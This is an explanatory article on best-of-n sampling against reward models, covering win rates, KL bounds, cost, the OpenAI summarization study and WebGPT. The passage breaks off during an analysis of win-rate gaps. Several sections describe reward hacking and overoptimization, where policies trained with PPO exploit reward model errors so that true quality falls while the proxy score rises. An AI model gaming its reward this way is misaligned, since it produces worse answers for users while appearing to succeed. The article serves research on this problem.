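# Best-of-n sampling against reward models

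## How best-of-n sampling works

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. For each prompt, the language model generates n answers, a second model scores each one, and the software returns the answer with the highest score. The second model is usually a reward model, which learns from human judgments about which of two answers is better. OpenAI researchers used the method in 2020 in work on summarizing Reddit posts, and it has since become the usual baseline for techniques that train the language model itself.

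### Drawing several answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the prompt and the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is usually tiny for an answer of a few hundred tokens. A second try at the same prompt therefore nearly always produces a different text, which may differ only in wording or also in substance.

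The n answers to a prompt are called candidates, and the unchanged model that produces them is called the reference model. A setting called temperature controls how much the candidates differ. At temperature zero, the model always outputs the most probable token, so all n candidates would be identical. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models, Lambert recommends temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 for generating candidates.

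### Training the reward model

Writing an ideal answer is slow and expensive, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there may be no single ideal answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is why annotators compare answers instead. They see a prompt with two answers and mark the one they prefer.

To turn these marks into scores, engineers assume a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

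P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

When two answers have equal scores, people prefer each one half the time. They prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point and 88% of the time when it leads by 2 points.

The reward model is a network that estimates r. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built theirs by taking a language model that could already write summaries and adding a layer that outputs a single number. This is still the common approach. The loss for each human comparison is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), which is 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred answers relative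 to rejected ones. According to Lambert, engineers typically make only one pass through the comparisons during training, because a reward model easily overfits them.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change how well the scores fit the human data. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0.

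### The same reward model in reinforcement learning

Most reward models are built for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm that researchers most often compare with best-of-n is proximal policy optimization, or PPO. It usually maximizes the score minus a penalty, β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. After training, the model needs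 to generate only one answer per prompt. Best-of-n instead leaves the weights unchanged and uses the reward model to choose among several answers to each prompt. When human preferences change, developers therefore need to update only the reward model, which *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) counts among the method's advantages.

### The algorithm on one prompt

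For a prompt x, the procedure is:

1. Draw n candidates y₁, …, yₙ independently from the reference model.
2. Compute the score r(x, yᵢ) of each candidate.
3. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and n is 4. The answers and scores here are invented.

| Candidate | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | About ten minutes. | 1.4 |
| B | Eggs are a good source of protein. | −2.1 |
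| C | Ten minutes in boiling water, then cool it under the tap. | 2.3 |
| D | Three minutes. | −0.6 |

The user sees only C. By the Bradley-Terry formula, C's lead of 0.9 over A corresponds to a 71% chance that a person would prefer C, so the choice between the top two is far from certain. If the model had generated only B and D, the user would have received "Three minutes", which is wrong. Best-of-n always returns one of the candidates, so the result can be no better than the best of them.

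Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the choice unchanged. C still comes first if we add 10 to each score, double them, or replace each score r with e^r (which turns the four into 4.06, 0.12, 9.97 and 0.55). Stiennon and colleagues list this as one of the method's benefits, along with its simplicity. PPO, by contrast, is sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty β. Best-of-n also compares candidates only within one prompt, so a reward model that scored every answer about cooking 3 points too low would still rank C first.

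### Win rate and distance from the reference model

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so each score can be replaced by a rank. Let an answer's rank u be the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score below it. If scores are continuous, so that ties never happen, the rank of an answer sampled from the reference model is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Best-of-n selects the highest-ranked of n independent samples. The probability that all n ranks fall below u is uⁿ, so the selected answer's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹.

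The win rate is the share of comparisons that the chosen answer wins against a single fresh answer from the reference model, with the reward model as judge. An answer of rank u beats a fresh one with probability u, and the average of u under the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is n/(n+1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show this without calculus in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Draw n+1 answers and give n to the best-of-n side and one to the other. Each answer is equally likely to be the best of all, so the best-of-n side holds it with probability n/(n+1). The formula does not depend on the quality of the language model or the reward model, so a reward model that assigned random scores would achieve the same win rate by those scores.

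The other result concerns how far selection moves the output away from the reference model. The usual measure is the KL divergence: take the answers that the new procedure returns, ask how many times more probable each has become, and average the logarithm of that ratio. With natural logarithms, which all the formulas here use, the unit is the nat. Under best-of-n an answer of rank u becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as probable as before. The logarithm of this is log n + (n−1)·log u, and the average of log u for the largest of n uniform numbers is −1/n. Hence

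KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ also never exceeds n, so an answer that the reference model gives once in a million tries cannot become more common than n in a million, however highly the reward model scores it.

Stiennon and colleagues gave the KL formula in a footnote, and much later work treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that for a model with a finite set of possible answers, the formula is only an upper bound, because draws can repeat. Their example is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward that favors 1. With n = 4, best-of-n returns 1 with probability 15/16. The true divergence is then 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. As n grows, the true divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, but the formula rises without limit. Ties also lower the win rate, to 72% at n = 4, where n/(n+1) would give 80%. The win rate levels off at 75% as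 n grows.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derived the same bound differently, by rewriting the ordered scores as functions of ordered exponential random variables. The paper also shows that equality requires a continuous, strictly increasing score distribution and a different score for every answer.

The correction hardly matters for long answers. If no single answer has probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overestimates the KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which is 0.002 nats for n = 1,000 and δ of one in a billion. The correction matters for short factual questions. When they asked a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for the capital of France, the formula was already well off at n of about 20. Because any error is an overestimate, published curves that plot quality against the formula's KL make best-of-n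 look somewhat less efficient than it is.

### How much the score rises

The win rate and the KL formula hold for any continuous distribution of scores. How much the score rises depends on the distribution's shape, and the usual starting assumption is a Gaussian. The expected maximum of n Gaussian draws has no simple exact formula, but numerical integration gives it precisely. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values for n up to 200 and compares approximations for larger n. The expected maximum is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean.

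| n | Win rate against a fresh answer | KL divergence (nats) | Expected gain in score (standard deviations) | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The limit is loose for small n, but it has roughly the right shape, rising steeply at first and then becoming very flat. Going from one candidate to four adds the first full standard deviation, while going from 64 to 1,000 adds 0.90 standard deviations for 936 more candidates.

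Mroueh proved a related limit that applies to any way of changing a model's output, including training. If the reference model's scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, with standard deviation σ, the average score cannot rise by more than √(2σ² · KL). At n = 16 this limit is 1.92 standard deviations, and best-of-n achieves 1.77. So for roughly Gaussian scores, no training method can raise the average score much more than best-of-n does at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Under assumptions it acknowledges are strong, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives that best-of-n samples roughly from the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for, with β close to σ/√(2 log n) for large n. Raising n therefore acts like weakening the penalty, but very slowly.

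Real scores need not be Gaussian. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies distributions in which the chance of a score beyond t shrinks like exp(−t^θ), up to scale. The expected maximum of n scores then grows like (log n)^(1/θ), which is √(log n) in the Gaussian case, θ = 2. It grows like log n when θ = 1 and like (log n)² when θ = ½. A heavy tail makes large n look more rewarding, but the answers improve as much as the scores suggest only if the extreme scores belong to extremely good answers. If those scores come from the reward model's mistakes, best-of-n largely selects answers that the model overrates.

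### Apparent gain and true gain

Selection works on the proxy reward, the score that the reward model assigns. What people care about is the quality that this score stands in for, which the literature calls the gold reward. Suppose both are Gaussian, each measured in its own standard deviations from the mean, with a correlation of 0.6. Then, for any candidate,

gold = 0.6 × proxy + 0.8 × e,

where e is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of the proxy score. (The 0.8 makes the variances add up: 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.) Best-of-n picks the candidate with the largest proxy score and pays no attention to e, so the winner's e still averages zero. The winner's expected gold reward is therefore 0.6 times its expected proxy reward, whatever n is. The gains in the table shrink to 0.62 standard deviations of true quality at n = 4, 1.06 at 16, 1.41 at 64 and 1.94 at 1,000.

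Win rates shrink as well. In this model, a judge who could see true quality would prefer the chosen answer to a fresh one about 68% of the time at n = 4, compared with 80% under the reward model's own scores. At n = 1,000, the judge would prefer the chosen answer about 93% of the time. The win rate of n/(n+1) under the reward model's scores follows from order statistics alone, so a developer needs an outside judge to measure how much the answers have improved.

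*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents the same effect in different units. It models the proxy reward as the gold reward plus independent noise, and finds that the expected gold reward rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each unit of proxy reward. This fraction, 0.36 here, is the square of the correlation between the two rewards. It agrees with the figure of 0.6 because one standard deviation of the proxy is 1.67 standard deviations of the gold reward, so raising the proxy by one standard deviation raises the expected gold reward by 0.36 × 1.67 = 0.6 standard deviations.

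Under the Gaussian model, true quality always rises a little as n grows, even though the gap between it and the reward model's score widens. Gao and colleagues note that their measurements contradict this. Past some point, the gold reward declined while the proxy reward kept rising, an effect known as overoptimization. The correlation between the two rewards on typical answers is thus a poor guide to large n, where the outcome depends on how the reward model behaves on the rare answers it scores highest.

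### What it costs

Each prompt requires n generations and n scorings. If answers run to 300 tokens, best-of-16 generates 4,800 tokens and discards 4,500 of them. Scoring normally takes less compute than generation, because a reward model processes a finished answer in a single pass while the language model has to produce it token by token. Scoring can take more compute if the reward model is much larger than the language model. The server also has to keep both models in memory.

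Generating more candidates takes more computation, but not necessarily much more time. The candidates do not depend on one another, so with enough hardware the server can generate them all at once. The user then waits about as long as the slowest candidate takes, plus the time for scoring. The server cannot show the answer word by word as it is generated, because it must score every candidate before choosing one.

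Outside research, n tends to stay small because computation grows in proportion to n, while the score grows only roughly with the square root of the logarithm of n. Stiennon and colleagues, who ran the method with up to 2,048 candidates per post, call it an inefficient way to optimize. Reinforcement learning requires a large amount of computation once, for training, and then only the normal amount for each answer. For a service that handles many prompts, that training soon takes less computation than generating extra candidates for every prompt.

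### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling", a name statisticians had long used for a different method. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the difference. The statistical method, which dates to von Neumann in 1951, samples from a target distribution q by using another distribution p that is easier to sample. It draws a value x from p and accepts it with probability q(x) / (M·p(x)), where M is a constant that q/p never exceeds. The accepted values follow q exactly, but the number of draws needed is unpredictable and can be enormous. Each draw is accepted or rejected independently of the others, whereas best-of-n draws a fixed number of candidates and chooses among them by comparison. Some work on language models does use the statistical method, including *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*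 (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), which uses a language model to generate the proposals.

Unlike best-of-n, a closely related procedure called "rewind-and-repeat" has an acceptance test. The software keeps drawing until an answer reaches a set score. Beirami and colleagues, who count both procedures as forms of rejection sampling, derived formulas that make them easy to compare. If the threshold lets a quarter of all answers pass, rewind-and-repeat needs four draws on average, and its result beats a fresh answer 87.5% of the time at a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 uses the same number of draws and wins only 80% of the time, but its KL divergence is just 0.64 nats. Best-of-10 wins 91% of the time at 1.40 nats. Rewind-and-repeat therefore wins more often for a given average number of draws, but best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence.

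The term "rejection sampling" is also ambiguous in work on language models. Lambert uses it to mean generating candidates, keeping those that score best and fine-tuning the model on them, which Meta popularized with its Llama 2 models. Best-of-n is the same procedure without the fine-tuning. A result for "rejection sampling" may therefore describe either an unchanged model with a selector that picks among its answers or a fine-tuned model that answers once.

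## OpenAI's summarization study of 2020: best-of-n as the baseline for reinforcement learning

Stiennon and colleagues mainly used PPO to produce better summaries of Reddit posts, and best-of-n had secondary uses. They selected summaries with it for annotators to compare, and those comparisons helped train later reward models. They also used it to test how reliable a metric remains when it chooses the best of many summaries. If a metric tracks quality, people should like the summaries that score highest on it, and should like them more as n grows.

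### Selecting by ROUGE and by reward models

The researchers doubted ROUGE, a standard metric in summarization research that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. When annotators compared two summaries from models fine-tuned on human-written examples, they preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For pairs from models trained with human feedback, the rate fell to about 50%.

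For the best-of-n experiment, a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters generated up to 2,048 candidate summaries per post. Four scorers each selected a winner: ROUGE, the project's two final reward models (1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters), and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 75% as much data. People then judged the selected summaries.

When best-of-n selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked at a smaller n and a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, then deteriorated much faster. This is partly because a summary with a perfect ROUGE score would be a copy of the human-written one, so it could be no better. Annotators preferred the final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, so better summaries were possible, and a reward model can select for them.

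The same appendix compares best-of-n with PPO. At the same average reward, annotators judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, a result the paper gives in one sentence, without the data. However, PPO had moved farther from the original model in KL divergence. The final PPO models were 14 and 18 nats away, compared with 5.2 nats for best-of-512. By the KL formula, best-of-n would need about 180 million candidates to reach 18 nats. PPO's KL divergence is probably larger because the measure counts every change in a model's output probabilities, including changes in phrasing that don't affect the reward.

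Best-of-n's short distance from the supervised model also protects it from over-optimizing the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO models against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One of those PPO models had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model, while best-of-2,048 cannot exceed 6.6 nats.

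### Why it became the usual baseline

Best-of-n needs no training, whereas PPO took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer. Best-of-n has two main settings, n and the temperature. PPO adds others, including a learning rate, a penalty strength and a second network that predicts rewards, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil a run. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found in *WebGPT* that best-of-n beat reinforcement learning for a question-answering model with a web browser, and one possible reason they gave was that best-of-n required no tuning.

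Best-of-n is simple, which makes its results easier to interpret. If a PPO model writes bad answers, the cause may be the reward model or the training. Bad answers from best-of-n mean that either the reward model ranked the samples wrongly or the pool contained nothing better, and researchers can tell which by reading the samples. A researcher with a new training method can therefore compare it with best-of-n, using the same reward model, to see what the training contributed.

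### Results for every n from one pool

In an appendix, Nakano and colleagues describe a more efficient way to estimate how well best-of-n performs. They generate one pool of N answers per prompt, with N at least as large as the largest n of interest, and calculate what best-of-n would return on average if its candidates were a random subset of that pool. Measuring best-of-64 directly would mean repeatedly generating 64 answers to a prompt and grading only the winner, and best-of-32 would need separate batches.

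Sort the pool by the score used for selection, from the lowest, S₁, to the highest, S_N. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The pool contains C(N, n) subsets of size n. The answer Sᵢ wins a subset if it belongs to it and the other n−1 members all come from the i−1 answers below it, which happens in C(i−1, n−1) subsets. If g is the grade that a separate judge gives, the estimate is

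Σ g(Sᵢ) · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N.

Every subset is itself a set of n independent draws from the model, so the average over all subsets is unbiased.

Suppose a second judge grades the four answers about boiling an egg (N = 4) from 0 to 10 and prefers short answers. For n = 2 there are six pairs. C wins three of them, A wins two and D wins one (against B), so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

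| Answer, by selection score | Second judge's grade | Weight, n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (−2.1) | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (−0.6) | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| A (1.4) | 8 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| C (2.3) | 7 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated grade | | 4.50 | 6.50 | 7.25 | 7.00 |

Four graded answers are enough to give the whole curve. It drops slightly at the end, where the reward model picks C but the second judge rates A higher.

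When n equals the pool size N, all the weight falls on one answer per prompt, so the curve is noisiest at its right-hand end. Researchers reduce this noise by averaging over many prompts and by making the pool larger than the largest n they report. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that, when ties are broken at random, the only correction needed is a small one: replacing each tied answer's grade with the average grade of its tied group. They also prove that results for n larger than the pool size cannot be determined from the pool, so a curve that is still rising at its end may turn down at larger n.

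### What makes a comparison fair

The choice of judge matters most, because the winner always scores well by the reward model that picked it. The grade has to come from people, known correct answers, or a model trained on other data. Nakano and colleagues trained a second reward model on a separate part of their comparisons. Its grades matched human preferences well up to n = 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected it to score answers too highly at some larger n.

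Researchers do not always use separate rewards for selection and evaluation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, cites earlier work in which best-of-n selected samples with the evaluation reward itself. This should have favored best-of-n, but the earlier work still concluded that a model trained by reinforcement learning did as well or better with one sample.

Computation is harder to equalize, because best-of-n does its extra work on every prompt, while reinforcement learning does it during training. One solution, used in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, is to express the value of a trained model as a number of samples from the untrained one. The same paper describes concurrent work by Wang and Ying, who compared reinforcement-learning versions of an image model with best-of-n from the original and found that the advantage of training shrank or reversed at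 large n. A comparison at a single n can therefore favor either method.

Temperature can also distort a comparison. Stiennon and colleagues generated their candidates at 0.7 but ran every model at temperature zero in their final evaluations, because that produced better summaries. Running a trained model at 0.7 to match the candidates would therefore put it at a disadvantage. A best-of-n curve also starts below the reference model's performance at its best temperature, so the first few extra candidates may only recover the quality lost to random sampling. Nakano and colleagues tuned the temperature and amount of training of their supervised model, and this alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and reinforcement learning.

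They raise another possible bias. Their reward model was trained mostly on answers from the supervised model and from best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for reinforcement learning. The final reward models in the summarization study were trained on both best-of-n and PPO summaries.

Length is a problem for any method that optimizes a reward model. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts which summary people prefer from which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference at equal length. The correction lowered the rate at which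 people preferred their largest PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to about 65%. Best-of-n with such a reward model also tends to select long answers, so both sides of a comparison need the correction.

### Where trained methods stand against it

Recent papers on learning from preferences still use Reddit summaries and include best-of-n. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) compares it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. On the Reddit posts, the expected win rate of best-of-n rose from 62.9% with one sample per prompt to 73.5% with 64, which approached the DPO model's result without DPO's training. On two other datasets, best-of-n improved on the reference model by about 24%, but the paper calls a direct comparison with DPO unfair there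 because the DPO model had trained on both datasets.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, asked how much reward any method could gain at a given KL divergence. The best possible distribution has a known form, π = π_ref · e^(r/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β · log(π/π_ref) + β · log Z. Average this once over the new distribution and once over the old one, and subtract. The Z term cancels, which leaves

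reward gain = β · [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

For Gaussian scores the two divergences are equal, and the expression reduces to √(2σ² · KL), which Mroueh had proved to be an upper limit. The new formula is exact for any distribution of scores, and researchers can estimate it from the reference model's answers alone.

The Apple team then measured four methods against this limit, using a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter model on harmful prompts. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every n up to 10,000. PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that compares each answer with others to the same prompt) fell well short of it at every KL divergence, although the team searched widely for good settings and reported each method's best run. This agrees with what Stiennon and colleagues noticed about PPO in 2020.

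The same reward model guided best-of-n, PPO and GRPO and scored their outputs, so the results don't show what people would prefer. Approaching the limit at large KL divergences also took almost 10,000 candidates per prompt, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues call impractical.

### Testing reward models by best-of-n

Developers also use best-of-n to decide which reward model to trust. Early benchmarks showed a reward model two answers and counted how often it scored the better one higher, which turned out to be a poor guide. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on *RewardBench*, the first widely used benchmark, had come to correlate negatively with the results of reinforcement learning. Another benchmark, RMB, includes a best-of-n test over 49 kinds of real-world use. *UXBench Pro* (2026) summarizes RMB's results as showing only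 a weak link between accuracy on pairs and the quality of the resulting models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark's pairs of answers with small best-of-n problems. For most of the 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. These prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth group uses prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow. It tests whether the reward model scores every correct answer above the wrong ones, without large differences among the correct ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

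To test whether benchmark scores predict best-of-16 results, the team had Tulu 3, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models each choose the best answer. The correlation was 0.87. Using Tulu 3 probably helped, because the stronger models the team had tried got more of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models less to decide.

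Results with reinforcement learning were very different. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 weak ones built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
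| 2 built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different sets of tests, so results can be compared only within a column. The benchmark identifies reward models bad enough to ruin training, but it is not useful above a score of about 50. Across the 14 reward models in that range, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72, calculated from the table's underlying figures. The reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best at choosing among 16 answers, and PPO with it raised the average by 0.4 points.

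The three reward models in the last row come from a different model lineage than the others. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were trained from the same base model, but the differences in their later training were enough to make PPO perform poorly. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the reward model.

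Later work has found the same gap with other kinds of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at only 0.38 with the results of reinforcement learning, while a score that also measured the quality of the reasoning reached 0.92. The 0.92 figure deserves some caution because the set of reward models included the paper's own, which had learned to reason in the way the score rewards. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, predicts the ranking of reward models better than two older tests do, but its rank correlations are only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results.

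A good best-of-n result can't replace a PPO test either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models performed about equally well at best-of-n, as judged by a larger reward model. When the researchers used them for PPO, two of the three soon led to reward hacking and falling quality. PPO can move much farther from the reference model than best-of-n does, so it can produce kinds of answers that never appear in a pool of candidates.

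The remaining worry about best-of-n is that it fails among the few top-scoring answers, which hardly affect a benchmark's average. At n = 64, half of all winners come from roughly the top 1% of the reference model's answers. Gui and colleagues looked for failures there by computing best-of-n curves from public pools of 32 answers per prompt, for 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on Python programming problems. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on those problems peaked at n = 2 and had dropped 5.9 points by n = 32. With three others, including one of 340 billion parameters, accuracy was highest with no selection, and best-of-32 lowered it by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

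Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer could have predicted this. They measured accuracy in the top eighth on half of the data and checked on the other half whether limiting n improved the results. The measure separated the cases that needed a limit from those that did not with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ordinary ranking accuracy, calculated on the same task and the same model's answers, scored 0.97.

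## WebGPT: choosing among 64 researched answers

In 2021 OpenAI applied best-of-n to a longer task than summarizing a post. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to research questions on the web and write paragraph-length answers with references. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each candidate answer came from its own research session, with separate searches, pages and quotations, so two answers to the same question could rest on different evidence.

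### Browsing, quoting and answering

WebGPT works in a text-only browser. At each step the model receives the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions, and outputs one command. It can search with Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back or quote a passage. The software stores each quotation with the page's title and domain. When the model stops browsing or reaches a limit (100 actions in the evaluations), it writes its answer from the question and the quotations alone. The software removes Reddit and Quora from the search results so the model cannot copy an existing answer.

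GPT-3 could not use these commands without training, so contractors first answered questions using the same browser. They recorded about 6,000 demonstrations, each taking around 15 minutes. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on these demonstrations, called behavior cloning, produced the reference model.

Contractors also compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, spending around ten minutes on each. Without doing their own research, they rated how trustworthy the references were, marked how well each claim was supported, and then gave an overall verdict. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. About 16,000 of the comparisons trained the reward model, and the rest were used for evaluation. Training used only the overall verdicts, because adding some of the more detailed ratings had not noticeably improved the reward model's accuracy.

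### What people preferred

The best system had 175 billion parameters, and a reward model of the same size chose among its 64 answers to each question. Raters preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not be expected to pass 50%.

Raters also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors, gave them much shorter instructions and removed the citations from WebGPT's answers, so the presence of citations cannot explain the result. The researchers still consider the comparison with demonstrators' answers more meaningful, because those raters could check references and had clearer criteria, and the answers were similar in style.

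To measure the effect of selection, the team compared best-of-64 with single answers from the same 175-billion-parameter model. Best-of-64 won 68% of the time. A version trained by PPO against the same reward model, also giving one answer per question, beat the original model 58% of the time. If these preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, best-of-64 would beat the PPO version about 61% of the time. The original model would win only about 37% of the time against the demonstrators, so selection would account for all of best-of-64's rise above human level.

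### Why reinforcement learning gained less

Nakano and colleagues suggest that generating many answers may help simply because it uses more computation. They found PPO useful when there was only enough computation for one answer.

Extra attempts are especially useful when browsing the web, because a search may lead nowhere and the model can't predict what a page contains before opening it. Reinforcement learning can improve how the model searches, but the trained model still gets only one attempt at each question. Best-of-n can make 64 attempts and choose among them based on what each one found.

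The team also suggested that PPO did worse because it needs tuning and because the reward model's training data may have made that model easier for PPO to exploit. The distances each method moved from the behavior-cloned model are consistent with such exploitation. The 175-billion-parameter PPO model gained less than best-of-64 despite moving much farther, about 12 nats measured over a whole session, compared with at most 3.2 nats for best-of-64.

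Combining PPO with best-of-n brought little benefit over best-of-n alone. Both optimize the same reward, so PPO may already have achieved some of the gain that selection would have provided. PPO also makes a model's answers more alike, which reduces the benefit of choosing among them. If training reduces the spread of Gaussian scores by a fifth, the gain from selection falls by 0.21 of an original standard deviation for best-of-4 and 0.47 for best-of-64. Training helps only if it raises the average score by more than this loss.

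DeepMind built a similar system, GopherCite, which answers with a quotation from a page found by Google Search. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, report how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported by its quotation:

| Model | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
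| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% (n = 64) | 66.9% (n = 16) |

Selection again helped more than reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning to selection seemed to hurt on factual questions and help on ELI5, but each set had only about 120 questions and the margins of error were 6 to 8 percentage points, so either difference could be due to chance. Menick and colleagues suggest that the result on factual questions may have been weaker because reinforcement learning reduced variety and because the training mix favored ELI5. GopherCite's candidates were also based on different search results, so selection chose among sources as well as wordings.

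Nakano and colleagues proposed changing the training objective so that a model learns to do well under best-of-n. Google researchers later did this in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024). Their training produced a mix of strong answers and more varied ones, and raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's best-of-32 accuracy on a math test from 26.8% to 30.8%. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection can therefore work together if training preserves useful variety.

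### From 98.5% to 68%

The best of 64 answers, as scored by the reward model, should outscore a newly sampled one in 64/65 of comparisons, or 98.5%. People preferred it in 68%. Several overlapping reasons could explain the gap.

The 98.5% includes every lead, however small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would prefer an answer that leads by 0.1 points only 52% of the time. Suppose the reward model were perfect and the scores of answers to the same question were Gaussian. People would then prefer the best of 64 to a fresh answer about 87% of the time if the standard deviation were 1 point, and about 68% of the time, the measured rate, if it were a third of a point. A low win rate can therefore mean that the candidates were similar in quality, even if the reward model ranked them correctly.

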